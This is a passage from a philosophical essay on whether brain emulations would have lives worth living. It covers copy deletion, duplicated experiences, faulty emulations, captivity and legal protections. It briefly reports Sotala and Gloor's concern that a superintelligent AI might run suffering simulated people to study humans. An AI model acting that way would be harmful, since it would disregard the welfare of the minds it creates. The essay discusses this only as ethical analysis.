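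Most people would skip a large part of their day, but their day is still good on balance. If its good hours are worth 100, its bad hours are worth about -60, which leaves 40. A few more hours of disliked work could cancel that out, so this finding is less reassuring than the slider results. MacAskill notes that the participants were richer and better educated than average, and that they included no prisoners or homeless people.

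Vinding's *Narrative Self-Deception* describes a small pilot study in which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger got a more negative answer. Students whose phones buzzed at random said 72% of the time that they wouldn't want to relive the moment just before the buzz. Metzinger put little weight on the figure, and wanting to relive a moment is a harder test than not wanting to skip it, because someone can be glad to have washed the dishes to music once and not want to do it again.

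Humans can only imagine skipping parts of their lives, but an emulation whose operator offered to pause it through each shift might choose more carefully, because it would have to live with its answer.

Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016) asked about something closer to the worst version of Hanson's world. Alexander had 1,090 of his followers choose between dying painlessly at once and working as a McDonald's cashier for sixteen hours a day, seven days a week, until they could no longer do the job. Respondents were split and felt strongly on both sides. One commenter said they would rather die. Another would take the job because there would be customers and co-workers to talk to and music during the cleaning, and anyone who hated it could stop and be euthanised. Euthanasia would not offer an emulation the same escape if its owner could reload it from a backup.

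People who called themselves happy, and those interested in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), were slightly more inclined to choose a hard life over death. If the first volunteers for emulation resemble them, they will accept worse conditions than most people would, even before any employer selects among them.

### Living without a working body

Patients with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually after a brainstem stroke. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 gave answers complete enough to use.

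The patients rated their lives from −5, as bad as the worst period they had ever known, to +5, as good as the best period before their illness. Forty-seven of the 65 (72%) gave a rating of 0 or above, and the researchers classed them as happy. Their median rating was +3, while the median for the other 18 was −4. Four of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it, and 58% of patients didn't want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped.

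Only about half of the happy patients wanted resuscitation, which is hard to reconcile with their happiness. They may have feared that a cardiac arrest would cause further brain damage, or thought their lives good enough to continue but not good enough to fight for. In a separate 2007 survey of 67 patients, *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, a larger share, two-thirds, wanted resuscitation. Two patients wanted euthanasia, though 27% had suicidal thoughts. When the researchers went back to 39 patients six years later, nearly 75% reported a stable or better quality of life, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. How disabled they had been at the start made no difference.

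Healthy people expect life with locked-in syndrome to be much worse than patients say it is. In a survey cited in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, 35.8% of healthy people said they would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they had the condition, and another 38.9% were unsure. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023), a review of the research, notes that relatives and carers also underestimate how well patients feel.

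An emulation with even a crude virtual body could move and speak, so it would have lost much less than these patients. Their answers are good evidence that losing a normal body need not make a life bad. They are also a reason not to rely on one's own horror at the idea of being software. But nearly two-thirds of the patients lived at home and as many had a partner, and unhappiness was associated with anxiety, failure to recover speech, and frustration at being unable to get out or enjoy hobbies. An isolated emulation with no free time would have several of the same complaints.

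Patients who had been locked in for longer were also happier, and Bruno and colleagues write that wellbeing may take a year to settle. An emulation that ran continuously could adjust in the same way. But if an employer started a new short-lived copy every morning from a state saved just after the scan, each copy would spend its working day in the first hours of the shock. Saving the state a year later would avoid this, but would take a year of computing.

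### Whether good moods pay

If employers set their workers' moods for profit, experiments on mood and output are evidence about how emulations would feel. Oswald, Proto and Sgroi found that comedy clips raised output by about 12%, and that students who had recently had a death or serious illness in the family did about 10% worse than others. On Dev's wage of $45 a day, a 12% gain is worth $5.40, far more than the few cents a day that a shared edit to his mood might cost.

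Evidence from real jobs is more mixed. Clément Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward followed about 1,800 telephone sales workers at British Telecom for six months, and used changes in the weather to separate the effect of mood on sales from the effect of sales on mood. Workers sold more in weeks when they were happier, mainly because they turned more of their calls into purchases. But Decio Coviello and colleagues found that a better mood lowered output among call-centre workers whose pay was mostly fixed. A good mood can help workers persuade customers, but it can also lead them to chat more with colleagues.

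Bryson and MacKerron cite a field experiment in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues randomly assigned some employees to work from home. Those employees got more done, were more satisfied and were less likely to quit. This shows that one change can benefit both employers and employees, though quieter surroundings at home may have raised output and mood separately.

Job satisfaction and performance are moderately correlated across whole careers. In 2001 Timothy Judge and colleagues pooled 312 samples with over 54,000 workers and estimated a correlation of 0.30. If that figure holds for the exceptional workers whom employers would copy, and both traits follow a bell curve, about one in seven of the top 0.1% of performers would be less satisfied than the average worker. Employers in most trades would therefore copy contented people, but in some trades they would make millions of copies of someone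 who was brilliant and unhappy.

These results make Bostrom's treadmill of permanent anxiety less likely in sales and similar work, but they are weak evidence about moods that a comedy clip can't produce. An employer with full control over an emulation's mind could test states far outside the human range, and the most productive ones might not resemble human happiness or misery.

### How far to trust the answers

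Memory distorts reports about the past. Kahneman and Riis point out in *Living, and thinking about it* that people judging a past period must recall how they felt and add up those feelings over time, and that they make mistakes at both steps. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, 32 volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one, which involved more pain in total but ended less painfully.

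An employer could exploit this. Ten pleasant minutes at the end of each shift would cost 28 cents in computing at $40 a day, and might lead a worker to remember a bad day as a decent one. With humans, researchers can avoid this problem by phoning people at random times to ask how they feel. With emulations, they could do even better by saving the lawyer's state at random moments, starting a copy from each one and asking it how it felt, all without the lawyer noticing an interruption.

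Surveys also leave out patients who have died. Unhappy locked-in patients may die sooner, which would make long-term patients look happier even if nobody had adjusted. This effect is limited, because over 80% of patients live at least ten years once doctors have stabilised them. If 80 of 100 patients survive and 72% of the survivors are happy, that is 58 people, so 58% of the original group would have been happy even if all 20 of the dead were unhappy. Missing answers are a bigger problem. The share of invited patients who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if all 103 people left out of the French analysis were unhappy, to 89%, if all of them were happy. Those who replied but skipped the key questions were in more pain than the rest, so the true figure is probably below 72%.

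Attrition among emulations would have no such limit if firms replaced everyone who gave up with copies of those who stayed.

The philosopher Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, doubts that people are good judges of their own lives. They remember good events more readily than bad ones, find a purpose in their misfortunes and tend to think they are happier than most. He mentions an American who was tortured as a prisoner of war in Vietnam, spent three of his eight years there in solitary confinement and later said he didn't regret the experience. Marsh also cites the philosopher Dan Haybron, who argues that people often overlook even their current moods, such as anxiety. An emulated worker might therefore sincerely call herself calm and be wrong.

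Marsh suggests that many lives are either too hard to assess or thoroughly mixed, and thinks this should worry anyone who plans to create a life. He doesn't conclude that most lives are bad. If people would call their lives good whether or not they were, their reports are poor evidence of a good life but aren't evidence of a bad one. People also get used to good things and stop counting them.

His argument seems right about how people judge their whole lives, but weaker against simple reports made in the moment. It is also a bigger problem for emulations than for humans. In a survey of a thousand different people, some will be too cheerful about their lives and some too gloomy, so part of the error cancels out. Dev's 200,000 copies would share whatever biases he had when he was scanned, so surveying all of them might be little better than asking him once.

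## Whether copies that live for only hours are harmed by deletion

In Hanson's scenario, most emulations at any moment are temporary copies, made for a task and deleted when it ends. Such a copy has an adult's memories and plans but may live for only an hour. That hour might be pleasant or dull, but we can also ask whether the copy loses anything by being deleted.

### Why most workers would last about an hour

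Hanson expects a short-lived copy's work to cost a half to a third as much as a long-lived emulation's, because nobody has to pay for the copy to rest. Whatever the copy learns is lost when it is deleted, so the method suits jobs where one day's work has little to do with the next day's. Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who does five operations a day. A hospital could save her state after a night's sleep and load it again whenever the current copy got tired, so no copy would need to sleep.

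The figure of an hour comes from research on fatigue. *The Age of Em* reports, in a passage Alexander quotes, that mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. After an hour, the lawyer is about 6% below her best and needs about six minutes of rest to recover. Her employer could start a fresh copy instead of paying for the break.

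In his TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson describes an emulated plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the past twenty years. In fact, a thousand copies of him did a two-hour job each day, and only one of them went on to the next day. He remembers 14,600 hours of plumbing, but he and his copies have done 14.6 million hours, or nearly 1,700 years of continuous work.

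For one of the plumber's copies, "a life worth living" could mean two things. Suppose his remembered life was worth +40,000 and his last two hours of plumbing are worth −1. If his life includes everything he remembers, it is worth +39,999, and he might sincerely say that he has had a wonderful life. If his life began when the operator started him, it is worth −1. Someone deciding whether to make the copy should use the second figure, because the remembered years happened whether or not the copy is made. Adding up the first figure for a thousand copies would also count the same childhood a thousand times.

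### A thousand workers who remember only holidays

Alexander imagines an extreme version of the plumber's situation, in which one emulation spends every day on holiday. Each morning, its employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and then deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant leisure, yet 99.9% of the emulations are working at any moment.

Under this arrangement, one day's holiday costs $40 in computing, or 4 cents for each of the 1,000 workers who remember it. Giving each worker its own day off would cost $40,000.

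Suppose a day of holiday is worth +10. The table shows how good the arrangement looks from memory and from experience.

| Value of a day's work | Average day that each worker remembers | Total experienced per calendar day |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +10 | +1,010 |
| 0 | +10 | +10 |
| −1 | +10 | −990 |

The middle column never changes, because nobody who works survives to remember the work. Human memory misleads people by distorting what happened, but these workers could remember their past perfectly and still not know what most of their days are like. If an interviewer asked how satisfied they were with their lives, all 1,001 might give the highest rating. A hedonist would ignore the ratings and ask how the work felt.

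The work might feel fairly good to a short-lived copy. Jessica de Bloom and colleagues found in a 2009 review that holidays make people slightly happier and healthier, but that the benefit fades soon after they return to work. A copy made just after a holiday and run for a day would get most of the benefit before it faded. Employers might find such copies profitable too. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that tests which state of mind makes its emulation most productive. For many bureaucratic tasks, she is most productive when she believes that she has just had a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation.

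However, a 24-hour shift is long, and it begins with a disappointment. Each morning, 1,001 emulations wake up remembering only holidays, and a thousand of them find that they have to work. They may know about the arrangement and have agreed to it, but each of them still has a worse morning than any it remembers.

### Forgetting a party

Hanson thinks that short-lived copies wouldn't regard their deletion as death. He compares a copy to someone who takes a drug at the start of a party, knowing that it will leave her with no memory of the evening. Towards the end, she could think that she is about to die, since tomorrow's person won't remember the party. Or she could think that she will still be there tomorrow and will just have forgotten it. Hanson predicts that copies will take the second view, "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along".

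Parfit made a similar comparison in *Reasons and Persons*, using sleeping pills he had taken himself. They left him awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half. During that half hour he was on a side branch of his own mental life, and the man who woke up would remember none of his thoughts from it. Parfit used this to argue that dying soon while an exact replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival.

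For software, it is hard to find a difference between forgetting a day and being deleted at the end of it, although a partygoer who forgets the night does keep the same brain into the morning. An operator can make an emulated lawyer forget her working day by restoring the state she was in at breakfast. Deleting her and starting a new copy from the breakfast file is exactly the same procedure. If making her forget the day isn't killing her, it is hard to see how deleting her could be.

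The comparison is less convincing for longer periods. Losing an evening is a small thing, but someone about to lose the year in which she met her husband might reasonably feel that part of her was dying.

The comparison with forgetting also covers only a copy's deletion, not the hours before it. An operation without anaesthetic would be terrible even if you forgot it, just as a party is worth going to even if you forget it. And if a copy is part of a larger creature, as Hanson expects copies to believe, then its bad hours are part of that creature's life. On that view, the emulation in the last row of the table, which remembers only holidays, is having a dreadful life and doesn't know about most of it.

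Hanson's prediction that emulations will be relaxed about deletion is stronger than his analogy. A lawyer who refuses to let anyone delete her copies has to charge enough to cover their rest, so she needs two or three times the hourly rate of a lawyer who doesn't mind. Alexander points out that only some emulations need to be relaxed about deletion, because they are the ones who will volunteer. Hanson also expects families of copies to encourage this attitude. In a passage of his book quoted on Econlib, he says that emulations who make a plan and then split up to carry it out will probably feel like the same person, while copies who openly disagree will feel less so. Families may therefore discourage open disagreement.

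This seems to conflict with Armstrong's prediction that competition will favour minds that cling to life. Both could be right if the minds that win care intensely about their line of copies continuing but very little about any one copy surviving.

This kind of selection affects welfare differently from the selection that worried Armstrong. If a copy doesn't want its own branch to continue, deletion frustrates none of its desires, so a desire theorist may see no harm in it. But this holds only if the copy still feels that way at the end of the hour. The consent was given before the copying, by someone who knew that one version of her would go home, and the copy is now the version facing deletion.

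An employer could edit a copy to remove these second thoughts. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an example from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose designers made it long to dive into the sun, and it joyfully approves of that design. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that creating it would still be wrong if its mission were trivial, because Sun Probe would show too little respect for itself. The same criticism might apply to a copy that gladly ends for one routine contract, though less so if the copy was made from a person who already saw things that way.

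People may not find Hanson's preferred attitude very foreign. In a series of experiments published in 2018, Sara Weaver and John Turri found that people consistently judged that one person could exist in two places at once. But the participants were judging someone else's case, and a copy with only an hour left might judge its own differently.

### What deletion takes away

According to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, death is bad because it deprives people of the good things they would otherwise have had. Suppose the operator could have let the lawyer's copy run for another 300 subjective years, and each day would have been worth +2. Deleting it after an hour deprives it of a total of about +219,000, far more than most humans lose by dying. If each day would have been worth −2, deletion spares it a total of about −219,000.

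Bradley and Saad note that an emulation could lose much more than a human by dying, because it might live indefinitely. This is a reason to worry about deleting emulations with good lives, but measuring the harm by the time lost has odd results. If copies could run for 300 years, deleting one that has run for a year would be slightly less bad than deleting one that has run for an hour, because it would have only 299 years left to lose. Deleting the last copy of someone would be no worse than deleting any other, because the last copy loses no more. An hour-old copy has all of an adult's plans, so its death can't be discounted the way philosophers sometimes discount a newborn's, on the grounds that a newborn has so little connection to its future self.

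An employer could reply that it would never have made the copy without being able to delete it, so the copy has gained a pleasant hour and lost nothing it could otherwise have had. People say much the same about animals raised for meat, but having given someone a good life doesn't usually entitle you to end it.

Others think that deletion takes away very little as long as a near-identical person carries on. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, says that deleting the last copy of an emulation should count as murder, while deleting one of several "seems at worst like property damage". He reasons that deleting the last copy deprives society of a unique store of knowledge and experiences. This explains why other people should object, but it doesn't address whether deletion harms the emulation itself.

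Schwitzgebel puts more weight on how far the copies have grown apart. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026) imagines two conscious AI neighbours, Shriya and Alaleh, who back themselves up once a year. In another version of the example, in *New in Draft*, Shriya is duplicated. If Shriya-2 dies the next day, her death seems much less tragic than an ordinary death. It matters more as the two become different people, with Shriya-2 raising an AI infant at home while Shriya-1 works late at a laboratory. He concludes that we must either keep a sharp line between life and death and accept that death often matters little, or accept that death comes in degrees.

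It seems better to treat a copy's difference from the original as a matter of degree, but hours are a poor measure of it. A copy of a lawyer that spends a year on routine leases may end up more like her than a copy that spends an hour learning that her daughter has died.

Alexander describes a scheme that these two accounts would judge differently. A thousand copies pool their retirement savings, and then all but one randomly chosen copy disappear. If each has saved enough for four days, the survivor gets almost eleven years. Total retirement is the same with or without pooling, so someone who counts lost days sees no gain. But someone who cares about whether a near-identical copy survives may think the scheme is excellent, because it gives the person a proper retirement.

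Bradley and Saad take a third view, that destroying a person typically wrongs that person seriously, whatever the owner hoped to gain. In their example, a company deletes many copies of its emulation during testing, and they regard each copy as a distinct person. The company can't plead self-defence, because most of the copies threatened nobody and it chose to create them. They think its best excuse would be that it had treated the copies so badly that continuing to live would be worse for them than being deleted, so welfare still has some relevance on their view.

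| What is bad about deletion | One-hour copy | One-year copy | Last copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It loses a good future | Very bad | Very bad | Very bad |
| Nobody near-identical survives | Hardly bad | Bad, depending on how far it has diverged | As bad as a human death |
| It destroys a person | Wrong, if the copy is a separate person | Wrong | Wrong |

Most of the dispute is about the "if" in the last row. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats every running instance as a separate subject, though it allows that instances that share information might form a larger whole. Bradley and Saad accept that a person may survive having her memory erased, and say that the deleted copies leave "no remnant of the past person". But when an hour-old copy of the lawyer ends, the lawyer still exists and has nearly everything the copy had. Bradley and Saad's argument is strongest for the last copy and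 for copies that have lived long enough to have something of their own.

A firm might try to avoid the problem by saving copies. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to store their state at least every five subjective minutes. Bradley and Saad doubt that this would help, because it is unclear when to save someone and the files might eventually be destroyed. A stored copy that nobody runs again has also lost its whole future. Slowing copies down might be better, since the lawyer would cost only 4 cents a day at a thousandth of human speed. But if a firm retired a thousand copies a day, its daily cost would rise by $40 each day, reaching $14,600 after a year.

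Many people care especially about the last copy surviving, even when each copy's odds are the same. Suppose an operator running a hundred identical copies can either delete 99 at random or take a 99% risk of deleting them all. Each copy has a 1% chance of survival either way, but only the first option guarantees that one survives. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, an online discussion of a similar choice, one commenter said that the guarantee is worth having only if survival through a copy means anything, but that taking it has no downside. Another asked whether people prefer it because they think identical copies share a single experience, or because they think two identical experiences aren't worth twice as much as one.

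### Whether a thousand identical hours count a thousand times

Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines a group of terminally ill 21-year-olds whose brains we could scan just before they die. We can emulate many of them once each, or emulate one of them many times, identically. All the lives would be good, and none would affect the outside world. Repeating one life would be cheaper, since it needs only one scan. If every repetition counts in full, we should repeat one life.

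Kent finds this hard to accept. He considers a strong view, that repeating a life adds nothing, and a weaker one, that it adds less than a new life would. For the strong view, he says that once a life has been "written" into the universe, writing it again doesn't seem to give the person anything more. He would be happy to get an extra year as an emulation, but hardly more grateful to hear that someone would run the same year again elsewhere. Fairness could also support the weaker view, because giving one patient a thousand lives and the others none seems unjust.

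Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argued that two brains in the same state have two experiences. If they shared a single experience, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, and torturing someone would be less bad if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks likely, every possible brain state already exists somewhere, so on this view nothing we did could cause any pain. A brain might also start producing experience when it entered a state that was new to the universe, then stop minutes later when it entered one that already existed elsewhere.

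Kent could accept that there are two experiences and still say that the second has no value. But Bostrom's point about an infinite universe also counts against this view, because if duplicate experiences had no value, nothing we did would add any.

Kent also asks how anyone can count copies when you could think of each wire in a computer as two thinner wires side by side, which would make one computer into two. Bostrom answers that imagining a line down the middle of a wire changes nothing, because if something blocked one half, the current would flow through the other. There are two computers only once insulation separates the halves, so that each could do something different. This is a good answer for clear cases, though Bostrom concludes that with leaky insulation there might be a fractional number of experiences.

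Kent's argument uses good lives and Bostrom's uses painful ones, and many people will agree with both. But someone who counted every repeated pain and only the first of each repeated pleasure would reach a very bleak view of copying. Five hundred identical good hours worth +1 each and five hundred identical painful hours worth −1 each would total −499.

The value of the arrangement for Alexander's workers depends heavily on how their working days are counted. If each working day is worth −1 and counts fully, the arrangement is worth −990 a day. If the thousand working days were identical and counted as one, it would be worth +9. If each further working day counted for 1% less than the one before, the work would come to about −100 and the total to about −90.

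Employers would have little use for copies that live identical hours, though, because a thousand identical lawyers would all draft the same contract. The copies' working days would differ at least in their clients and documents. Kent argues that small differences can't matter much, because if an exact repetition adds nothing, one in which a single pixel briefly looks a different shade adds almost nothing. It is unclear whether a thousand different leases are similar enough for this to apply. Kent is wary of going further, because the same reasoning could assign less value to the lives of humans with similar jobs and habits. Anyone who thinks the thousandth copy's afternoon of contract review hardly counts would need to explain why this doesn't also apply to the thousandth human lawyer.

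## Faulty emulations, captivity and legal protection

Reviewing contracts for an afternoon is easy to bear, even for a copy that stops running afterwards. The emulations most likely to have lives far below the zero level are those badly harmed by an engineering mistake or by a cruel or indifferent person who controls the machine.

### Emulations that come out damaged

Even in his optimistic 1994 essay, Hanson wrote that an emulation with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, and so would most early models that got important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. He thought very crude fingers and eyes or ears might be enough to make life worth living. Modeling hormones looks harder. The best fly models still largely leave them out, and a human emulation built the same way might start to panic and have no mechanism for calming down.

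Animals will probably be emulated before humans. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Anders Sandberg (2014), a neuroscientist then at Oxford, argues that researchers should assume an emulated animal could have any mental property the original has, and treat it accordingly. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example of pinching an emulated mouse's tail, which he thinks shows the same cruelty as pinching a real mouse's tail.

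The rule doesn't require anyone to believe that the emulated mouse feels pain. If it feels nothing, researchers have taken a little unnecessary care, but if it feels pain and they assumed it didn't, they may have tortured it. In a 2015 blog post, *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, Sandberg adds that researchers have motives for assuming that emulations feel nothing. The assumption saves work and avoids arguments at planning meetings, and once people have decided that something doesn't matter, they find it painful to change their minds. He also doubts that a simulation's size settles whether it can suffer. Cotterill's CyberChild, a simulation that worries him, had only 21 neurons in each region, but it linked many brain regions into something like a whole organism.

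Following the rule with emulated mice would be fairly easy. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg suggested giving them virtual painkillers and said their virtual surroundings might need improving if they were too boring. A programmer could block pain signals completely, without a drug's side effects, but only if they knew which signals carry the pain.

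The rule also has a gap, because it is based on the original animal. A faulty emulation of a mouse might be terrified in a cage where the real mouse, given food and bedding, would probably be fine. Bradley and Saad go further and warn of "alien harms", kinds of suffering that humans can neither undergo nor imagine.

A damaged human emulation might be unable to tell anyone that something was wrong. Gizmodo reports Sandberg's warning that emulations could have rights and still lead lives not worth experiencing, or be unable to express their wishes. He asked when we should shut such emulations down, and whether we would store them indefinitely instead. Locked-in patients can at least blink, but if an error cut off an emulation's speech and movement, its operators might see only a silent program. If they left it running at 100 times human speed over a 63-hour weekend, it would live through almost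 nine months.

Storing such an emulation seems clearly better than leaving it running, and usually better than deleting it, because it feels nothing while paused and someone may learn to repair it. But somebody has to notice the distress first. If researchers had recorded the volunteer's brain in pain and at rest, they could make the emulation stop automatically whenever its activity looked like pain. Bradley and Saad doubt that such monitoring would be reliable, because an unfinished emulation may spend a long time in states no human brain has been in. They add that a company has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself.

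In Bradley and Saad's main example, a company builds an emulation from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers. The emulation is incoherent at first, reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis after the equivalent of several million years of processing, and thinks coherently after about another million. Bradley and Saad don't offer this as a forecast. A faithful emulation of one person should need much less trial and error, because it starts from an arrangement of neurons that already worked.

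Even a little trial and error could be terrible for the minds involved. Suppose engineers run a thousand faulty versions of the contract lawyer for a day each, at a welfare level of −50 a day, before they get one that works, and that one lives for 300 years at +2 a day. The total is about +169,000, so someone who adds up welfare will approve. But if the faulty versions are separate people, each of them had only one dreadful day, and somebody else got the good life. Bradley and Saad compare this to stealing from one person and giving a generous gift to a stranger.

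### Metzinger's case for not starting

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger concludes that nobody should make such minds. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, he imagines scientists who want to engineer infants with cognitive and emotional deficits to study how they develop. He hopes no ethics committee in a democracy would allow it. He argues that the first conscious machines could be like those infants. They would experience their own deficits and have no lobby or representative on the ethics committee. In 2021 he called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so.

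His comparison fits the first human emulations well. A mature technology might produce no damaged minds, but engineers can only develop it through early attempts. An adult volunteer, unlike an infant, can agree to the risk, though the emulation is the one that wakes up damaged.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, objects that a ban would give up the benefits of emulation and could leave the work to unscrupulous people on a black market. I don't think a black market is a near-term worry. If a human emulation needs 20,000 H100 chips at up to 700 watts each, it draws up to 14 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A ban would therefore be easiest to enforce when faults are most likely, which seems to me a good argument for a temporary ban.

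### Captives and copies

Even an emulation that works perfectly can end up under the control of someone who would mistreat it. Chomanski borrows a definition on which you are extremely vulnerable to someone if you need a thing in order to flourish, can get it only from that person, and that person is free to refuse. For an emulation, that thing is the computer it runs on. Small children are similarly vulnerable, but they grow out of it, and most have parents who love them.

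Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, points out that someone could illicitly copy an emulation without detection. Hanson noted in 1994 that torturing an emulated mind could leave no direct physical evidence. A human victim usually has injuries, and her relatives usually report her missing. Nobody would report a stolen copy of the lawyer missing, because the lawyer is still at her desk and doesn't know about the theft.

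Copying also lets one person hold far more captives. A kidnapper has to guard and feed each one, while a thief with one file needs only enough hardware to run a million copies. Suppose a million owners each run a thousand emulations whose days are worth +1, and one further owner runs ten million copies of a stolen file at −100 a day. His copies cancel out the other owners' total of +1 billion a day, using about 1% as much hardware. Rescue is harder too, because if police find and delete 999 of a thousand stolen files, the last one can still be used to make new copies.

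Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, in a 2017 paper on superintelligence, use the term "suffering risks" for outcomes with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than Earth has seen so far. They argue that these risks are comparable to human extinction in severity and probability, and that people with very different values have reason to prevent them. They worry that a superintelligent AI might run simulated people to learn how humans behave, with no reason to pay them or keep them comfortable. Their claim about probability is a judgement based on little data, and copying multiplies good lives as easily as bad ones. But they are right that extreme cases can dominate the total, even if nearly every owner treats emulations decently.

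The best-known fictional version is "Lena" (2021), a short story by the writer qntm, written as an encyclopedia article about the first runnable scan of a human brain. Courts rule that the man who was scanned has no say over how the scan is used, and people around the world learn which lies and threats will keep each new copy of him working.

### Whether low wages would protect them

Hanson's argument that low wages make slavery unprofitable has some historical support. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* cites the economist Paul Krugman's account of serfdom, which had withered away by 1300, when Europe was crowded and labour was cheap. Serfdom took hold in Russia in the sixteenth century, after gunpowder had opened the steppe to settlement and workers became scarce. One of Hanson's readers added that when wages barely exceed running costs, even a small cost for watching slaves could wipe out the profit.

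Hanson concludes that two reforms, minimum wages and limits on copying, would make it more profitable to secretly run emulations as slaves, because they would keep wages above the cost of running an emulation.

Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether pain would make emulations work well. Hanson says threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour. Caplan, on Econlib, replied that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to quit, and gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't leave and quickly built him a bomb. In his view, past slave owners used rewards as well as terror because they didn't know what each slave could do. An owner who executed everyone below the 90th percentile would have lost nine-tenths of his workers. Caplan imagines an emulation's owner finding out what it can do by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death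 incentives, then threatening all the others with horrible pain if they achieve less.

One weapons programme is weak evidence, especially since its scientists also had privileges and many believed in the work. But human slave owners could never test copies of a slave, so we can learn little from Hanson's historical evidence about how well that would work.

Low wages make it unprofitable to enslave emulations for their labour, but they don't deter an owner who wants something else. One of Caplan's readers imagined a religious group that obtains a copy of you, decides you are a sinner and puts the copy in a simulated hell. A violent ex-husband might want revenge. Such owners would care about the price of hardware rather than what the copy could earn. Wages in Hanson's scenario are low because hardware is cheap, so cruelty would be cheap too. If an emulation cost $10 a year to run, a figure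 Hanson uses as an example, $1,000 would keep a hundred copies in hell for a year.

### Captivity under a careful owner

People trying to be responsible could also treat an emulation very badly. In Bradley and Saad's example, the company has to check that its emulation is safe before releasing her. It lets her believe she has escaped, to see what she does. When she makes an undesirable choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive. This stage takes about 10 million subjective years, followed by about 10 billion more across her copies.

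Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment. The company creates her to be used, destroys versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, monitors her thoughts, exploits her, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. They add that there may be other wrongs nobody has thought of.

They also consider the obvious remedies. Wages aren't fair if she can't access the money or look for another job. Her consent means little if the company engineered it, and she can't give informed consent to tests that only work if she doesn't know about them. A welfare officer could defend her inside the company, but not against the armies and customers who use her later. Enough pleasure might outweigh the pain, but they cite Schwitzgebel's point that you can't justify punching a colleague in the nose by saying you once got her a pay rise. They also doubt that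 companies would pay for the pleasure, given how many people buy the cheapest meat.

Bradley and Saad make a good case that the company wrongs her, but that doesn't settle whether her life is worth living. A hedonist would count the bereavements and ignore surveillance she never notices, while an objective list theorist might think constant deception could ruin a life by itself. Bradley and Saad's point about consent is weaker for a faithful emulation of one volunteer, who could be told about the tests and agree to them before the scan. A volunteer with a long record of decent behaviour might also need less testing.

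### Who would enforce what

Chomanski asks whether it can be right to create anyone so vulnerable. He imagines a genie who will turn a frozen embryo into a child if a man named Balthasar accepts a remote control that can alter the child's mind or kill the child. Accepting would be permissible in a world of perfectly just people but not in a world of sadists. Chomanski thinks that in our world the answer depends on whether institutions can stop people from abusing such power, and that the people who run those institutions are no better than the rest of us.

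| Protection | What it would prevent | Who would enforce it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause during tests | Long runs of faulty emulations | Laboratories and inspectors | Distress that nobody recognises |
| Ownership of one's hardware | Eviction and forced editing | Courts and police | Emulations too poor to own any |
| Encryption and tamper-resistant chips | Theft and secret copying | Chip makers and data centres | Files that thieves already have |
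| Right to stop running | Suffering without end | Hardware makers and courts | Captors who keep backups |
| Limits on copying | One bad case becoming millions | Governments acting together | Hidden computers |
| Lawsuits by outsiders | Abuse of those who can't complain | Courts | Abuse that no outsider sees |

The ownership and encryption rows come from Sandberg, who would give emulations strict privacy and either ownership of their hardware or legal protection for it, because the hardware is in a sense their body. Hanson's 1994 version was cruder, with physical "skulls" that destroy themselves if someone breaks in. Both would make theft harder, but encryption would also help a torturer by keeping inspectors from seeing into his machines. Regulators could still license large computers and require each one to report how many emulations it runs, without reading their thoughts. That might work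 while emulations need thousands of chips, but not once the hardware to run them fits on a desk.

A right to stop running matters most for an emulation whose life is not worth living. The owner may have backups, so the right would have to cover every saved state, and something outside the owner's control, such as a chip that won't load revoked files, would have to enforce it. In 2010 George Dvorsky, who wrote the Gizmodo article, proposed seven rights for emulations. One is a right not to be shut down against one's will, but the list includes a right to be shut down only if "self-determination" covers it. An emulation that can't speak couldn't use such a right, so the person being scanned would need to leave instructions beforehand about when to pause it. Emulations that employers have selected for a strong will to live might not use the right however bad their lives became.

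Limits on copying would do the most to contain a disaster, since a thief's millions of copies would be illegal whatever he did with them. By raising wages, the limits would also increase the temptation to enslave emulations, which worries Hanson. They still seem worth having, because low wages would not protect emulations from sadists, while inspections for illegal copies might find both slaves and the sadists' victims.

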